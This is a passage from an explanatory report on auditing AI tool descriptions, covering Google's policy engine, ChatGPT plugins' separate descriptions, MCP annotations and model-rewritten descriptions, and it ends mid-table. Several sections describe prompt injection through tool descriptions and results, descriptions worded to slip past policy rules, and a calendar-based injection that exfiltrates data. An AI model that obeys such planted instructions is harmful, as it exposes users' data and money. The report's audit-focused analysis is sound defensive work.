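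Google cites no experiment for this claim. It is plausible for someone who works at the video service and already knows what the items are. "Search for items" would help an outside auditor as little as it helps the model. The auditor would also want to know things the improved version leaves out, such as whether the tool stores the searches.

Google also advises administrators to word their rules to match the tools' descriptions and parameters. One of its examples of a bad rule is "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours." Google objects that "angry" is subjective, that the hours have no time zone, and that "give money back" doesn't match the parameter `refund_amount`.

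If a rule works best when its wording matches the description, editing the description can change how the engine applies the rule. Suppose the marketing tool's author changes its description from "Starts a marketing campaign" to "Schedules messages to customers who have opted in." The new text may be equally true and more useful to the calling model, but the engine must now determine whether scheduling messages counts as initiating a campaign. The tool's name still indicates that it does, and a capable model may well recognise the connection without the name. Google gives no figures on how often such an edit changes a verdict.

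The person who edits the description may work for a different company from the administrator who wrote the rule, and neither may know what the other has written. A tool's author could also choose bland wording so that fewer rules seem to apply. As with other automated reviewers, an instruction hidden in the description might influence the verdict directly.

An administrator can reduce this dependence by attaching a rule to a specific tool. The engine then considers the rule whenever the agent proposes a call to that tool, so the description no longer has to show that the rule is relevant. Google also has a dry-run mode, in which the engine logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. Whenever someone notices that a description has changed, running this mode in a test environment would reveal some altered verdicts.

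### A restriction in the last 150 characters

The engine accepts up to 1,000 characters for the description of a server, 750 for a tool and 300 for a parameter. If a text is longer, the engine cuts it to the limit and logs a message. (Google's table labels the server "Tool" and the individual tool "Action", so a hasty author could easily take 1,000 characters as the limit for a tool.)

Google doesn't explain the limits, but long descriptions would make each check more expensive. In its sample log entry, the engine used 1,816 tokens of input to judge one refund.

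The invented `refund_order` tool shows what the cut can do. Suppose the shop joins the text for the model and the text for the auditor into one description of 821 characters, then adds a last sentence: "Never refund a gift-card order without written approval from the shop manager." This brings the description to exactly 900 characters.

| Characters | Content | What the engine receives |
|---|---|---|
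| 1–407 | What the tool does and when to use it | Everything |
| 409–745 | Where the money goes, spending limits, irreversibility, customer data | Everything |
| 747–821 | Owner and date of the last change | The word "The" |
| 823–900 | Manager's approval for gift-card orders | Nothing |

The shop also has a rule: "Deny any refund that lacks an approval required by the tool's description." A customer asks for $80 back on a gift-card order and confirms the amount, and the calling model proposes the refund. The engine would probably allow it, because the call matches the request, the amount is below the $200 limit, and the engine's copy of the description doesn't mention approval. That copy also includes the advice to "go ahead without asking again" once the customer has confirmed.

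Google doesn't say whether the calling model receives the full description. The sequence suggests that it does, because the gateway contacts the engine only after the model has read the tool definitions and responded. Google also says the governance software cuts a description when it receives it. If the model does receive the full description, the engine that should catch the model's mistakes is missing the approval requirement that the model has read.

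Other software shortens the copy of the tool description that the calling model reads. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cuts descriptions off at 2KB, or about 2,000 characters of plain English, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*. Anthropic advises authors to put critical details near the start.

Stating the restrictions first also works for Google's engine. If the shop moves the gift-card sentence to the beginning, the engine will read it. But the cut then removes the sentence about the customer's personal data, so the shop should also shorten the text to 750 characters. Dropping the owner and date removes 76 characters, only about half of the excess.

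The administrator can also write the gift-card restriction into the rule, which can be up to 5,000 characters long. The engine then receives the restriction regardless of the description's length, but it still needs a way to tell whether the customer paid with a gift card.

### What remains after the call

If the gift-card refund goes through, an auditor may want to know why the engine allowed it. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* includes a sample log entry for a refund. The entry contains the tool's name, the verdict, the number of tokens and a rationale, which is that the call fits the user's request and complies with a rule about the length of order numbers. It does not contain the tool's description, the call's arguments or the other available tools.

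An auditor who compared such an entry with the shop's 900-character description would probably conclude that the engine had ignored the approval requirement. The message about the cut could correct this mistake if the auditor found it and could connect it to the right call, but Google doesn't specify what the message contains.

Another log on Google's platform, which Google Cloud made generally available on 30 October 2026, can record metadata, such as token counts and errors, for every request to a model. It never records prompts or responses, which companies can opt in to logging separately. Google also turns on OpenTelemetry tracing by default for new agents built with its Agent Development Kit and deployed on its platform.

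The value of such a trace as evidence depends on what the software records. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. In the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a tool's execution should include the tool's description if available, but includes arguments and results only if someone turns them on. The span for the model's response can include the chat history and the definitions of all available tools, but these are also off by default.

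OpenTelemetry has since narrowed its advice against recording the list of tool definitions, so that it covers only the optional parts. Its schema for this list requires only each tool's type and name. The description and input schema are among the parts that software should leave out by default. A log that follows this advice can show which tools the model could choose from, but not their descriptions.

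For a description to serve as evidence of why the model made a call, the record needs six things:

| What to record | What an auditor can establish with it | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text that the model received | What the author had told the model | Recommended for the tool that ran, off by default in the full list |
| Version of the tool and its text | Whether a reviewer had approved this text | No field for a tool's version among the AI attributes |
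| Time of the call | Whether the call came before or after an edit | Part of every span |
| Other tools on offer, with their descriptions | What alternatives the model had | Names and types in the list, descriptions off by default |
| Arguments | What the model asked the tool to do | Off by default |
| Result | What the tool reported back | Off by default |

The record of a call should take the tool description from the request that the client sends to the model, because the server's version may differ. Claude Code, for example, adds a sentence to some descriptions and shortens long ones. The Claude API rejects input schemas that offer alternative sets of parameters at the top level, so Claude Code merges the sets and explains in the description which parameters belong together. A log that copied the description from the server would miss that explanation. If Google's policy engine is in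 use, the record also needs the engine's shortened copy of the description and the rules in force at the time.

The list of other tools should preserve their order. Models can favour a tool for its position alone, so an auditor who didn't know the order could wrongly attribute a choice to the wording.

OpenTelemetry leaves descriptions out because they are large. Twenty tools with descriptions of 750 characters each come to 15,000 characters, so an agent that called its model 10,000 times a day would log about 150 MB of mostly repeated text. The company could instead store each distinct list once and log only a 32-byte hash of it with each call, which would take about 320 KB a day. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that production systems store prompts and outputs separately and put a reference to them in the span. Because descriptions can change after review, the company has to keep the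 old lists as well as the current one.

Arguments and results raise a harder problem because they often contain customers' data, and OpenTelemetry warns that both may be sensitive. Tool definitions rarely contain such data, so a company could keep them longer than the rest of the record.

With a complete record, an auditor can rerun the request many times, with and without the sentence in question, to test whether it influenced the call. This works only while the model is available. Google, for example, discontinued Gemini 2.0 Flash on its platform on 1 June 2026. Repeating the policy engine's decision may be even harder, since Google's sample log entry has no field for the model used to make it.

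## ChatGPT plugins and their two separate descriptions

The invented shop joined its two texts for `refund_order` into one description. ChatGPT plugins, OpenAI's first system for connecting ChatGPT to outside services, kept two such texts separate. OpenAI announced them in March 2023, with Expedia, Instacart and ten other companies as the first providers. The plugins in OpenAI's current directory are a later system with the same name.

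Each provider published a manifest, a short file about the plugin. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the manifest held a machine-readable account of what the plugin could do and how to invoke it, along with documentation for users. The `description_for_human` field held the text for users, and `description_for_model` held the text for the model.

### Where each text appeared

Users saw the human-facing text in the plugin store, where they chose what to install. They could turn on up to three plugins for a conversation. OpenAI then gave the model a compact description of each one in a message "invisible to end users", according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*

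The interface did not show users the model-facing text, but the text was not secret. *插件清单* ("Plugin manifest"), a Chinese translation of OpenAI's documentation, includes a warning that the whole manifest goes to the user's client and may be visible there. Anyone could copy the text by opening the browser's developer tools in the plugin store.

In its first documentation, OpenAI allowed 120 characters for the human-facing text and 8,000 for the model-facing text, and warned that the model-facing limit would decrease over time. OpenAI later cut the human-facing limit to 100 characters and left the model-facing limit unchanged. Several approved plugins in *plugins.json*, an archived copy of the store's list from 2023, have human-facing texts of 101 to 116 characters, which fit only the older limit.

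OpenAI said it added the second field so that its text could be "better tailored to the model". The documentation, as quoted in the thread *Difference between description for model and the openapi info plugin*, mentions tailoring the text to the model's context length and using keywords to improve "plugin prompting". Context length is an odd reason for a field 80 times as long as the other, because three plugins with full-length texts would have taken up about 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens that the standard GPT-4 of the time could hold.

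### The to-do list example

OpenAI's example manifest was for a to-do list plugin, and its wording changed between versions of the documentation. The early version below comes from another Chinese translation, *OpenAI 聊天插件开发 2* ("OpenAI chat plugin development 2").

| Version | Human-facing text | Model-facing text |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | "Manages your TODOs!" | "An app for managing a user's TODOs" |
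| Early quick-start guide | "Plugin for managing a TODO list", then a sentence on adding, removing and viewing items | The same text |
| Later documentation | "Manage your TODO list", then the same sentence | "Help the user with managing a TODO list", then the same sentence |

The two descriptions in each of these pairs don't differ in substance, so a developer who learned from them could reasonably have wondered why there were two fields. The later texts share a sentence that ends with "your TODOs", which in the model's version reads as if the list belonged to the model.

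### Three real pairs

Real plugins made more use of the second field. Of the first 27 entries in *plugins.json*, only two have identical texts. In about ten, the model-facing text includes instructions on how to write or present the answer, which the human-facing text leaves out. Three of the 27 show what a person could miss:

| Plugin | Human-facing text | What only the model-facing text contains |
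|---|---|---|
| AI Chatbot Builder | "Build AI chatbots with ALL your business content, in a secure/business-grade platform." | A list of topics that should trigger the plugin, among them "hallucinations", "citations" and "website" |
| US Federal Law | "Get up to date access to Federal law." | Instructions to use it for all questions about federal law, and to summarize how the law applies to the issue |
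| Vio.com | "A better deal on your next hotel, motel or accommodation booking." | An instruction to heed any instructions that come back with the search results |

Someone who read only the human-facing description of AI Chatbot Builder would not expect ChatGPT to send a general question about citations to a company that sells chatbots. The harm was limited because the plugin could run only for people who had turned it on.

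A user of the US Federal Law plugin would expect to look up statutes. The model's instructions also cover immigration and criminal cases, and a summary of how the law applies to someone's case is closer to legal advice than to a search result. Only the human-facing text claims that the law is up to date, so if that was false, it misled the people who read it but not the model.

Vio.com's pair of descriptions is the hardest to audit. The company could send the model new instructions with every set of hotels, so even a reviewer who had read both descriptions wouldn't know what the model would be told. To find out, an investigator would need the server's replies.

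The human-facing text was often less informative than the model-facing one. The Lingo plugin's human-facing text was "Direct Access to the Japanese Lifestyle with One Click", while its model-facing text expl
ains that it searches Japanese shopping sites. None of the 27 human-facing texts states what data the plugin keeps. Providers could use the separate field for a sales line, and they had little reason to use its 100 characters to answer an auditor's questions.

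### How developers used the longer field

OpenAI's policy prohibited deceptive or unnecessary instructions in the manifest, including any that "attempt to steer or set model behavior". OpenAI's best practices also advised against controlling ChatGPT's mood or personality, prescribing specific triggers, or promoting the plugin to users who hadn't asked for that kind of service. OpenAI's example of a good description was a plain statement that the to-do list plugin can add, remove and view the user's items.

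Approved plugins often departed from this advice. The model-facing description of Drink Maestro, which supplies recipes, contains instructions to act as a silly bartender and use jokes, puns and many emojis. AI Chatbot Builder's list of topics seems to conflict with the advice on triggers. A developer pointed out in the thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)* that Expedia's approved plugin sent instructions with its results, including one never to mention companies other than Expedia and its brands.

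Developers in that thread couldn't tell how much steering OpenAI allowed. One had good reason to want some, because the model would call the plugin correctly but often fail to mention that the data it showed wasn't quite what the user had requested. An instruction to display the data set's full name seemed to fix this in many cases, but a ban on all steering would have ruled it out. In *How are the ai-plugin.json and OpenAPI spec converted*, someone went further and hoped that installing a plugin could load a prompt for the whole session.

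It was also unclear which text made the model call a plugin. Besides the manifest, each provider supplied an OpenAPI specification, a standard file that lists a web service's operations and has its own description field. According to OpenAI's walkthrough, ChatGPT used that field to decide whether a plugin was relevant. This led one developer to ask what `description_for_model` was for. One person replied that it prompted the model to use the plugin. Another developer understood that the OpenAPI description triggered the plugin and `description_for_model` shaped the answer. Someone suggested putting a different description in the OpenAPI file to see what changed, but nobody in the thread reported a result.

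An auditor who didn't know which description had influenced the model's choice also couldn't have used either one as good evidence of why the model made a call.

### The lengths of 127 model-facing texts

*Understanding ChatGPT prompt engineering through plug-ins manifests*, an informal analysis from May 2023, gives the lengths of the model-facing descriptions of all 127 plugins then in the store. The author copied the manifests from a browser and had ChatGPT calculate the statistics with the Wolfram plugin.

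| Measure | Characters |
|---|---|
| Shortest | 16 |
| 25th percentile | 117 |
| Median | 280 |
| Mean | 820.53 |
| 75th percentile | 984 |
| Longest | 7,881 |

About three quarters of these texts exceeded the 100-character limit that OpenAI later set for descriptions meant for people. A few very long texts make the mean almost three times the median. The 12 longest, which the post lists as outliers, contain 52,325 characters, half of the total.

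The author concludes that about half the developers weren't taking the field seriously. Length is poor evidence for that, since a plugin with one simple function may need only a sentence. The author also mistakenly claims that 68% of the texts lie within one standard deviation (1,346 characters) of the average. That rule holds for a bell curve but not for lengths as lopsided as these, where the range would start below zero.

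### What became of the two fields

OpenAI stopped users from starting new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024 and ended existing plugin conversations on 9 April. By then, Microsoft had adopted both description fields for its Copilot assistants.

Microsoft still has both descriptions in version 2.4 of its plugin manifest for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the latest version it had announced by May 2026. The human-facing text is mandatory, and Copilot may ignore anything beyond 100 characters. The model-facing text is optional, and its cutoff is 2,048 characters. At least 12 of the 127 texts from 2023 are longer than that. Each function in a plugin also has its own description, which Microsoft defines with OpenAI's earlier phrase, "better tailored to the model".

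Microsoft's manifest can include a further text for people. Before Copilot sends data to a plugin, it normally asks the user to confirm, and shows the data. The developer can write the title and body of this confirmation. Microsoft gives the example of a function called `GetBudgets`:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Model | "Returns details including name and available funds of budgets, optionally filtered by budget name" |
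| User | "Do you want to allow searching for budgets?" |

The user's version is easier to read, but it omits that the function returns the available funds. If the developer writes no confirmation text, Copilot shows the user the function's description, which is the same text the model reads.

Another sample on the same page shows how easily two texts about the same operation can contradict each other. The operation's summary is "Create a new reminder", but its description is about creating a new budget with a name and due date. Presumably someone copied the description from a different example and forgot to change it.

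Microsoft (2023) gives a sample for changing the Windows theme, from version 2.2 of the manifest, in which the confirmation text is a placeholder that apparently has the model write the question. If so, the developer's manifest doesn't contain the words the user approves, and an auditor would need a record of what appeared on the screen.

OpenAI's current plugins also have separate text for people, but only for the plugin as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, the manifest's `shortDescription` and `longDescription` control what people see when they install the plugin. The tools come from an MCP server, and each has a single description for both the calling model and the directory reviewer. This description must match the tool's behaviour. A user who reads only the listing may still miss the text that the model acts on, as in 2023.

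### When the person and the model read different words

The main objection to separate descriptions is that a person may approve one while the model follows the other. A provider can write a reassuring description for people and put the instructions that affect the model's behavior in the other. A reviewer of a single shared description may misjudge the effect of a sentence but has at least read it. *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, an early commentary, called the model's field a likely place for injected instructions, and security researchers have since demonstrated hidden instructions in tool descriptions.

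Honest developers can cause the same problem by updating only one text. Suppose the invented shop raises its refund limit from $200 to $500. The developers correct the model-facing text the same day, because the agent keeps refusing refunds it could now make. Leaving the old $200 limit in the auditor's text causes no visible failure, so that error could last for months.

Letting reviewers see both texts and requiring the texts to be consistent answers the objection. The content can still differ, since identical texts would defeat the purpose of separating them. The model doesn't need the owner's name, and a user doesn't need the date format for an argument. But the human-facing text should disclose any instruction in the model-facing text that affects the user's money or data, when the tool runs, or whether the model asks first.

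Under this rule, a reviewer could pass the 2023 plugin Text Count. Both of its texts say that it counts words and characters, and the model-facing text adds that the model should always use the plugin for this and never count by itself. Someone who installed a word counter would expect that instruction. AI Chatbot Builder would fail until its provider shortened the list of topics or told users about it. Vio.com would also fail, because a reviewer can't compare a text with instructions the server hasn't sent yet.

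Showing reviewers both descriptions isn't enough unless the rules also require the descriptions to agree. OpenAI had the complete manifests in 2023 and still approved these plugins. The policy that developers quoted banned deceptive instructions but didn't require the two descriptions to match.

The extra reading would have been manageable at first, since the 127 model-facing texts came to about 104,000 characters, or a little over an hour's reading. Today's directories are larger, and a plugin may have dozens of tools, so a program would have to do much of the comparison. Shi and colleagues' paired questions might work here, although they tried them only on descriptions and code. The descriptions would still need to be checked against the code.

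Users could benefit from the same access. A confirmation dialog could show the short human-facing text first and let users open the model's version with one click. Few people would usually open it, but anyone who doubted the short text could compare the two.

The rule also has to cover updates. If a directory stores a hash with each approval, as Bharti recommends, it should compute the hash from both texts together. An edit to either text would then trigger a new comparison, and the shop's reviewer would see the new $500 limit beside the old $200 one.

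## Structured labels in the Model Context Protocol

The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 had a separate prose text for each audience, and the two could become inconsistent. MCP instead gives each tool one prose description, and the tool's author can put some of the facts that people and client software need into fixed fields. These fields are a display title and four true-or-false hints.

### The title and the four hints

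According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the change that added the hints. The hints entered the protocol in the 26 March 2025 revision. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no change to them in the current revision, dated 28 July 2026.

| Field | Meaning | Default | What a client could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | A readable name for the tool | None | Show it on screen |
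| `readOnlyHint` | If true, the tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | If true, the tool may destroy something as well as add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | If true, repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry a failed call if true |
| `openWorldHint` | If true, the tool may deal with an open-ended range of outside entities | True | Check the results for untrusted content if true |

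The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that write, so the four hints can distinguish ten kinds of tool, two that only read and eight that write. The original documentation, *Add documentation for tool annotations*, gives three examples. A web search is read-only and open-world. A tool that deletes a file is destructive but idempotent, because deleting the same file again has no further effect. A tool that creates a database record is non-destructive but not idempotent, because a second call adds a second record.

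The defaults are pessimistic, so if an author fills in nothing, the client should assume the tool writes, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A missing label then leads to an unnecessary confirmation, whereas optimistic defaults could let a deletion run without approval. According to MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), the defaults were also supposed to encourage authors to label their tools, but most servers still come without labels. MCPProxy sells software that acts on these labels, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers also reported in March 2026 that many servers lack them and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

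### One label, several definitions

Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and the read-only or destructive hint, whichever applies, because Claude uses these hints to decide whether to ask the user before a call. OpenAI requires an explicit true or false for three hints (read-only, destructive and open-world), even where the default would be correct. It treats the idempotent hint as optional, according to a developer in the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*.

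An explicit value is better evidence than a default. If the destructive hint is missing, a reviewer can't tell whether the author thought the tool was dangerous or forgot the field. If the author sets the hint to false and the code deletes files, the reviewer can point to a false statement.

However, the companies define the destructive hint differently. In MCP's original documentation, a tool that only adds records isn't destructive. OpenAI agrees, but also counts irreversible sends and transactions as destructive, so a tool that sends an email could need the label even though it deletes nothing. In its checklist, Anthropic asks for the label on tools that "modify or delete data", which could include a tool that adds a record. An auditor who finds `destructiveHint: true` therefore has to know which definition the tool's author was using.

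Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. The changelog doesn't define an important change. The destructive hint would be an obvious way to identify one, but OpenAI may use other information as well.

The user who approves a call may never see the hints. In March 2026, the MCP maintainers knew of no client that showed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in use was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on. For now, the hints mostly help software decide whether to ask the user.

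### Labels for refund_order

All but one of the labels for the shop's invented `refund_order` tool would be easy to set. The tool isn't read-only, and it is destructive under OpenAI's rule because nobody can reverse the refund. It also isn't idempotent, because if the connection dropped after a partial refund of $50 and the client tried again, the customer could receive $100.

The open-world hint is harder to set. The refund leaves the shop, but it can go only to the card that paid for the order. The shop could defend false, because OpenAI allows that value for a tool confined to a bounded private account, even if another company hosts the service. The MCP maintainers note that "external" can mean anything outside a corporate network or anything beyond the local machine, and under either reading the shop might choose true.

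If the shop chooses true, all four values match the defaults, so a client that honours the defaults would handle the tool the same way if the shop had left the fields empty. The hints therefore add little for dangerous tools and help most with harmless ones such as `get_order`, where they remove needless prompts.

| Fact about the tool | Where the author can put it |
|---|---|
| It changes something | `readOnlyHint: false` |
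| Nobody can reverse a refund | `destructiveHint: true`, without the reason |
| A repeated call may pay twice | `idempotentHint: false` |
| No refund above $200 | A maximum in the input schema |
| No more than $500 per customer per day | Description only |
| It reads the customer's name, email address and order history | Description only |
| The customer must confirm the amount, or a manager must approve | Description only |
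| When to call it, and when to prefer `replace_item` | Description only |
| Owner and date of the last change | Description only |

If the open-world hint were set to false, the tool would have the same four values as one that deletes the oldest message in an inbox, but an auditor would want to treat the two very differently.

The $200 limit can go into a fixed field, but not into a hint. Input schemas in MCP use the JSON Schema standard, which lets an author set a maximum value for an argument, here 20,000 cents. The calling model and the reviewer both receive this number, and the protocol requires servers to validate their inputs. The daily limit depends on a customer's earlier refunds, so a fixed maximum can't express it.

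The privacy gap affects `get_order` more than `refund_order`. `get_order` is read-only, so Claude could run it without asking, even though it exposes a customer's personal data. The "read-only" label is accurate but could reassure a reviewer too much.

### Claims by the server's author

An annotation can be as false as a description, and the same author writes both. The MCP maintainers give the example of a server that marks a tool as read-only but deletes the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore distrust annotations from servers they have no reason to trust.

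This limits their value most for servers the user knows little about. When Hosmer proposed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title. As a compromise, the specification treats every field as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

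The maintainers now consider the title useful even from an untrusted server, reasoning that the worst outcome is a bad display name. Hosmer's view seems safer for approval prompts. A user who sees only "Look up an order" and an order number may approve a refund. In such a prompt, a false title can do as much damage as a false read-only hint.

A company that runs its own servers knows who set the labels and can correct them. It can also base access rules on them. MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers, uses the labels to help sort calls into three permission levels (read, write and destructive), and a company can give an agent access to only some of these levels. But the maintainers warn against treating a label as a guarantee. To make sure a tool can't send data out, a company needs network controls or a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach.

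Correct labels on every tool still wouldn't show how dangerous the tools are in combination. The maintainers use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In one demonstration, researchers put malicious instructions in a Google Calendar event. An agent read the event through a calendar server and could then follow the instructions using a tool that ran code on the user's computer.

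The shop's agent could have all three if it also had a tool for sending email. A customer's message might contain an instruction to look up someone else's order and send the details to a given address. `get_order` would be correctly marked as read-only, so it would run without a prompt. The email tool's label might stop the attack, but only if the user noticed whose data the message contained.

### Whether the model sees the hints

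The hints form a separate channel only if clients don't pass them to the calling model. The first purpose the original documentation lists for them is to provide information for the user interface "without affecting model context". Dumbris likewise writes that an agent usually receives a tool's name, description and input schema, but no indication of whether the tool modifies data.

Practice varies, though. MCPProxy includes the annotations in its tool-search results, where the agent can read them. The tidyverse documentation for ellmer, a library for using language models in R, describes annotations as "additional context to the LLM". OpenAI's directory rules group titles and annotations with "other model-readable fields", which suggests but doesn't prove that ChatGPT's model can see the hints.

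Some of the people proposing changes to MCP also assume that the model reads the labels. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) writes that one problem with the current labels is that models avoid tools marked as destructive. He offers no measurements, but models could react to the label this way only if they saw it. In the same discussion, another developer suggested a new hint to tell the model how quickly a tool's data goes out of date.

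The separation therefore depends on the client. If a client passes the hints to the model, an audit should treat them as part of the tool definition, and the record of the call should include them, because they may have influenced the call. A tool's author would also have a second reason to label a risky tool as harmless, because the label might lead the model to call the tool more often as well as reduce the number of confirmation prompts.

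### Proposals for more labels

Anyone who wants to change MCP submits a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). A Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, discusses those about labels and can recommend changes but not adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four:

| Proposal | What it would add | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862, Tool Resolution | Labels for one particular call | Client software |
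| SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Labels on data that tools send and receive | Client software and policy engines |
| SEP-1984, Comprehensive Tool Annotations | More labels for governance and user experience | Administrators and users |
| SEP-2417, Model Preferences for Tools | To judge by its title, preferences about which model uses a tool | Client software |

All four were still drafts in July 2026, meaning each had a sponsor and was under informal review. None became part of the revision released that month.

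SEP-1862 is a proposal for tools that can do several things. A `manage_files` tool that can read and delete must carry the destructive label, so the user gets a warning even when a call only reads a file. Under the proposal, the client would first send the server the intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with labels for that call, which here would be read-only. Anthropic's directory avoids the problem by making developers split such tools. The proposal wouldn't change anything for `refund_order`, because a $5 refund is as irreversible as a $200 one.

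The server would return the whole definition, not just the labels. Connor Peet of Microsoft asked what a client should do if the input schema had changed, since the model would already have written its arguments for the old schema. The description could change too, so a directory that approves definitions in advance would need a rule against new wording at this stage. Otherwise, the reviewer's copy would no longer match what the client received.

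SEP-1913, by Morrow and Reichel, targets dangerous combinations of tool calls. A tool's result could carry labels such as `sensitiveHint` or `privateHint`, which would stay with the data as it moved through the session. If `get_order` returned data marked as private, the client could require approval before any later call to an outside service. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) wrote a trial version, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which also lets servers declare the kind of data involved (health, financial or personal, for example), where it goes and how severe the outcome could be. The shop could then use a fixed field to state that its tools handle personal data.

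Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of what became SEP-1984 because it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently with the new labels. That is now the first question the maintainers ask of any proposal. The test is a sensible way to keep the protocol small, but it works against auditors. Fields recording that the payments team owns `refund_order`, or that a manager approved its spending limit, would probably fail because no client would act differently based on them.

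None of the four proposals would add a separate human-readable description. The three others that the maintainers listed in March wouldn't either, as each would add a single hint. The May 2026 copy of Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* has 36 accepted or final proposals, and none of their titles suggests such a description. MCP lets a server mark parts of a tool's result as meant for the user, the model or both, but tool definitions have no such field.

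An author who wants a second text today can put it in `_meta`, a part of the tool definition that accepts custom fields. The maintainers recommend this as a way to try out an idea before proposing it. The shop could store its auditor's text there under a name it chooses and display it in its own review software, but other companies' clients wouldn't be programmed to look for it.

### OpenAI's written justifications

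Until recently, OpenAI collected a text meant only for reviewers. In April 2026, its *Apps SDK* told developers submitting an app to provide "a detailed justification for each" of the three required hints. It described incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection.

At some point OpenAI made the submission form refuse apps without these explanations. In the forum thread on improvements to the form, OpenAI staff said this should prevent rejections over missing explanations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT App Submission Import*, the June 2026 format for submission files, required three explanations for every tool.

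For `refund_order`, if OpenAI had accepted a tool of this kind, the shop might have written:

| Hint | Value | Invented justification |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | "Moves money from the merchant account to a customer's card." |
| `destructiveHint` | True | "Nobody can reverse a refund once the payment processor accepts it." |
| `openWorldHint` | False | "Can pay only the card that was used for the order." |

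These sentences stated facts that the true-or-false values left out. They also didn't have to share space with usage guidance, and the author had no reason to word them to attract calls. But they were still the author's claims, so a reviewer had to check them against the tool's behaviour.

The form couldn't ensure that the justifications were informative. The file format accepted any text with at least one visible character, so "x" would have passed. OpenAI also described the file as generated by Codex, so a model may have written many of the justifications. A fluent explanation therefore didn't prove that the developer had thought about the label.

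OpenAI still required justifications on 31 August 2026 but had dropped the requirement by October. It gave no reason in the new guidelines or the changelog. Justifications may have become less useful because the automated checks can compare a label with the tool and flag a mismatch without the author's explanation. Developers now have to justify a label only if they appeal against such a finding.

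Without the justifications, the shop would have to use the description both to tell the reviewer that refunds are irreversible and to tell the model when to issue them.

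## Descriptions rewritten by a model for a model

The author of a tool description can have a language model draft it, test it on sample requests and edit it where the calling model makes mistakes. The human reviewer then has to judge wording that no person chose, and may not see that wording at all if the model edits the description after the review.

### Anthropic's Slack and Asana tools

In September 2025, Anthropic published its guide to writing tools, most of which came from improving its internal tools in this way. Among them were tools for Slack and Asana. The process has four steps:

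1. Claude Code explores the tools and writes dozens of test tasks, each with an outcome that a program or a model can check.
2. An agent attempts each task and writes down its reasoning and feedback.
3. A developer pastes the transcripts into Claude Code, which edits the tools and their descriptions.
4. The developer tests the new versions on held-out tasks, which played no part in the editing.

The tasks have to be hard enough to expose a poor description. Anthropic gives "Search the payment logs for purchase_complete and customer_id=9182" as a weak example. This task states what to search and which terms to use, so a model could pass it with almost any description. In the stronger version, customer 9182 reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent must find the relevant log entries and any other customers with the same problem.

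Anthropic found that tools edited by Claude did better on held-out tasks than the "expert" tools written by its researchers or by Claude itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because Claude could change the tools' code as well as their descriptions. This freedom helps an auditor, since an editor that sees both the code and the descriptions can keep them consistent.

Anthropic also describes a problem it fixed by improving only the tool's description. When it launched Claude's web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. A reviewer would have had little chance of predicting this mistake from the original description, and it appeared only when someone looked at the calls.

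OpenAI's staff recommend much the same approach. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Can app metadata and tool descriptions improve how ChatGPT discovers tools*, ManuelDario asked how to get a travel app's tools called for requests such as "Do I need internet for Japan?" OpenAI replied that there were very few known best practices. It recommended making the tool's intent clear, leaning on model-written descriptions because models are "fairly good at writing for themselves", and writing many tests and hill-climbing on them, which means making a change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating.

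### Verification-Guided Context Optimization

Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*, automated this kind of hill-climbing at Amazon. Their method covers three texts for each tool: a summary that search software uses to find candidate tools, the description from which the model chooses, and the explanations of the parameters. It looks for the documentation that leads to the most correct calls:

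$$\widetilde{D} = \arg\max_{D}\ \mathrm{eval}\big(M(D, X),\, Y\big)$$

Here *D* is the documentation, *M* the calling model, *X* a set of user requests and *Y* the correct calls for them. The software handles the three kinds of text in turn. For the tool descriptions, it works as follows:

1. The calling model handles the requests with the current descriptions, and the software collects the cases in which it chose the wrong tool.
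2. An editing model receives these cases, the current descriptions, a list of common faults and some examples of edits. It analyses each error and rewrites only the descriptions of the tools involved.
3. The calling model handles the requests again with the new descriptions.
4. The software keeps the new descriptions if the score has risen and otherwise returns to the old ones.

For instance, if the model books a hotel when the user wanted a flight, the editor might find that both descriptions use the word "reservation" and add a sentence to each to distinguish the two tools.

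The main test used the 100 most common tools in xLAM, a public collection of requests and correct calls. Claude Sonnet 3.5 called the tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited their descriptions. In DRAFT, the strongest rival method, a model also rewrites documentation after trying out the tools, but it edits the documentation as a whole.

| Measure | Original texts | DRAFT | Li, You and colleagues' method |
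|---|---|---|---|
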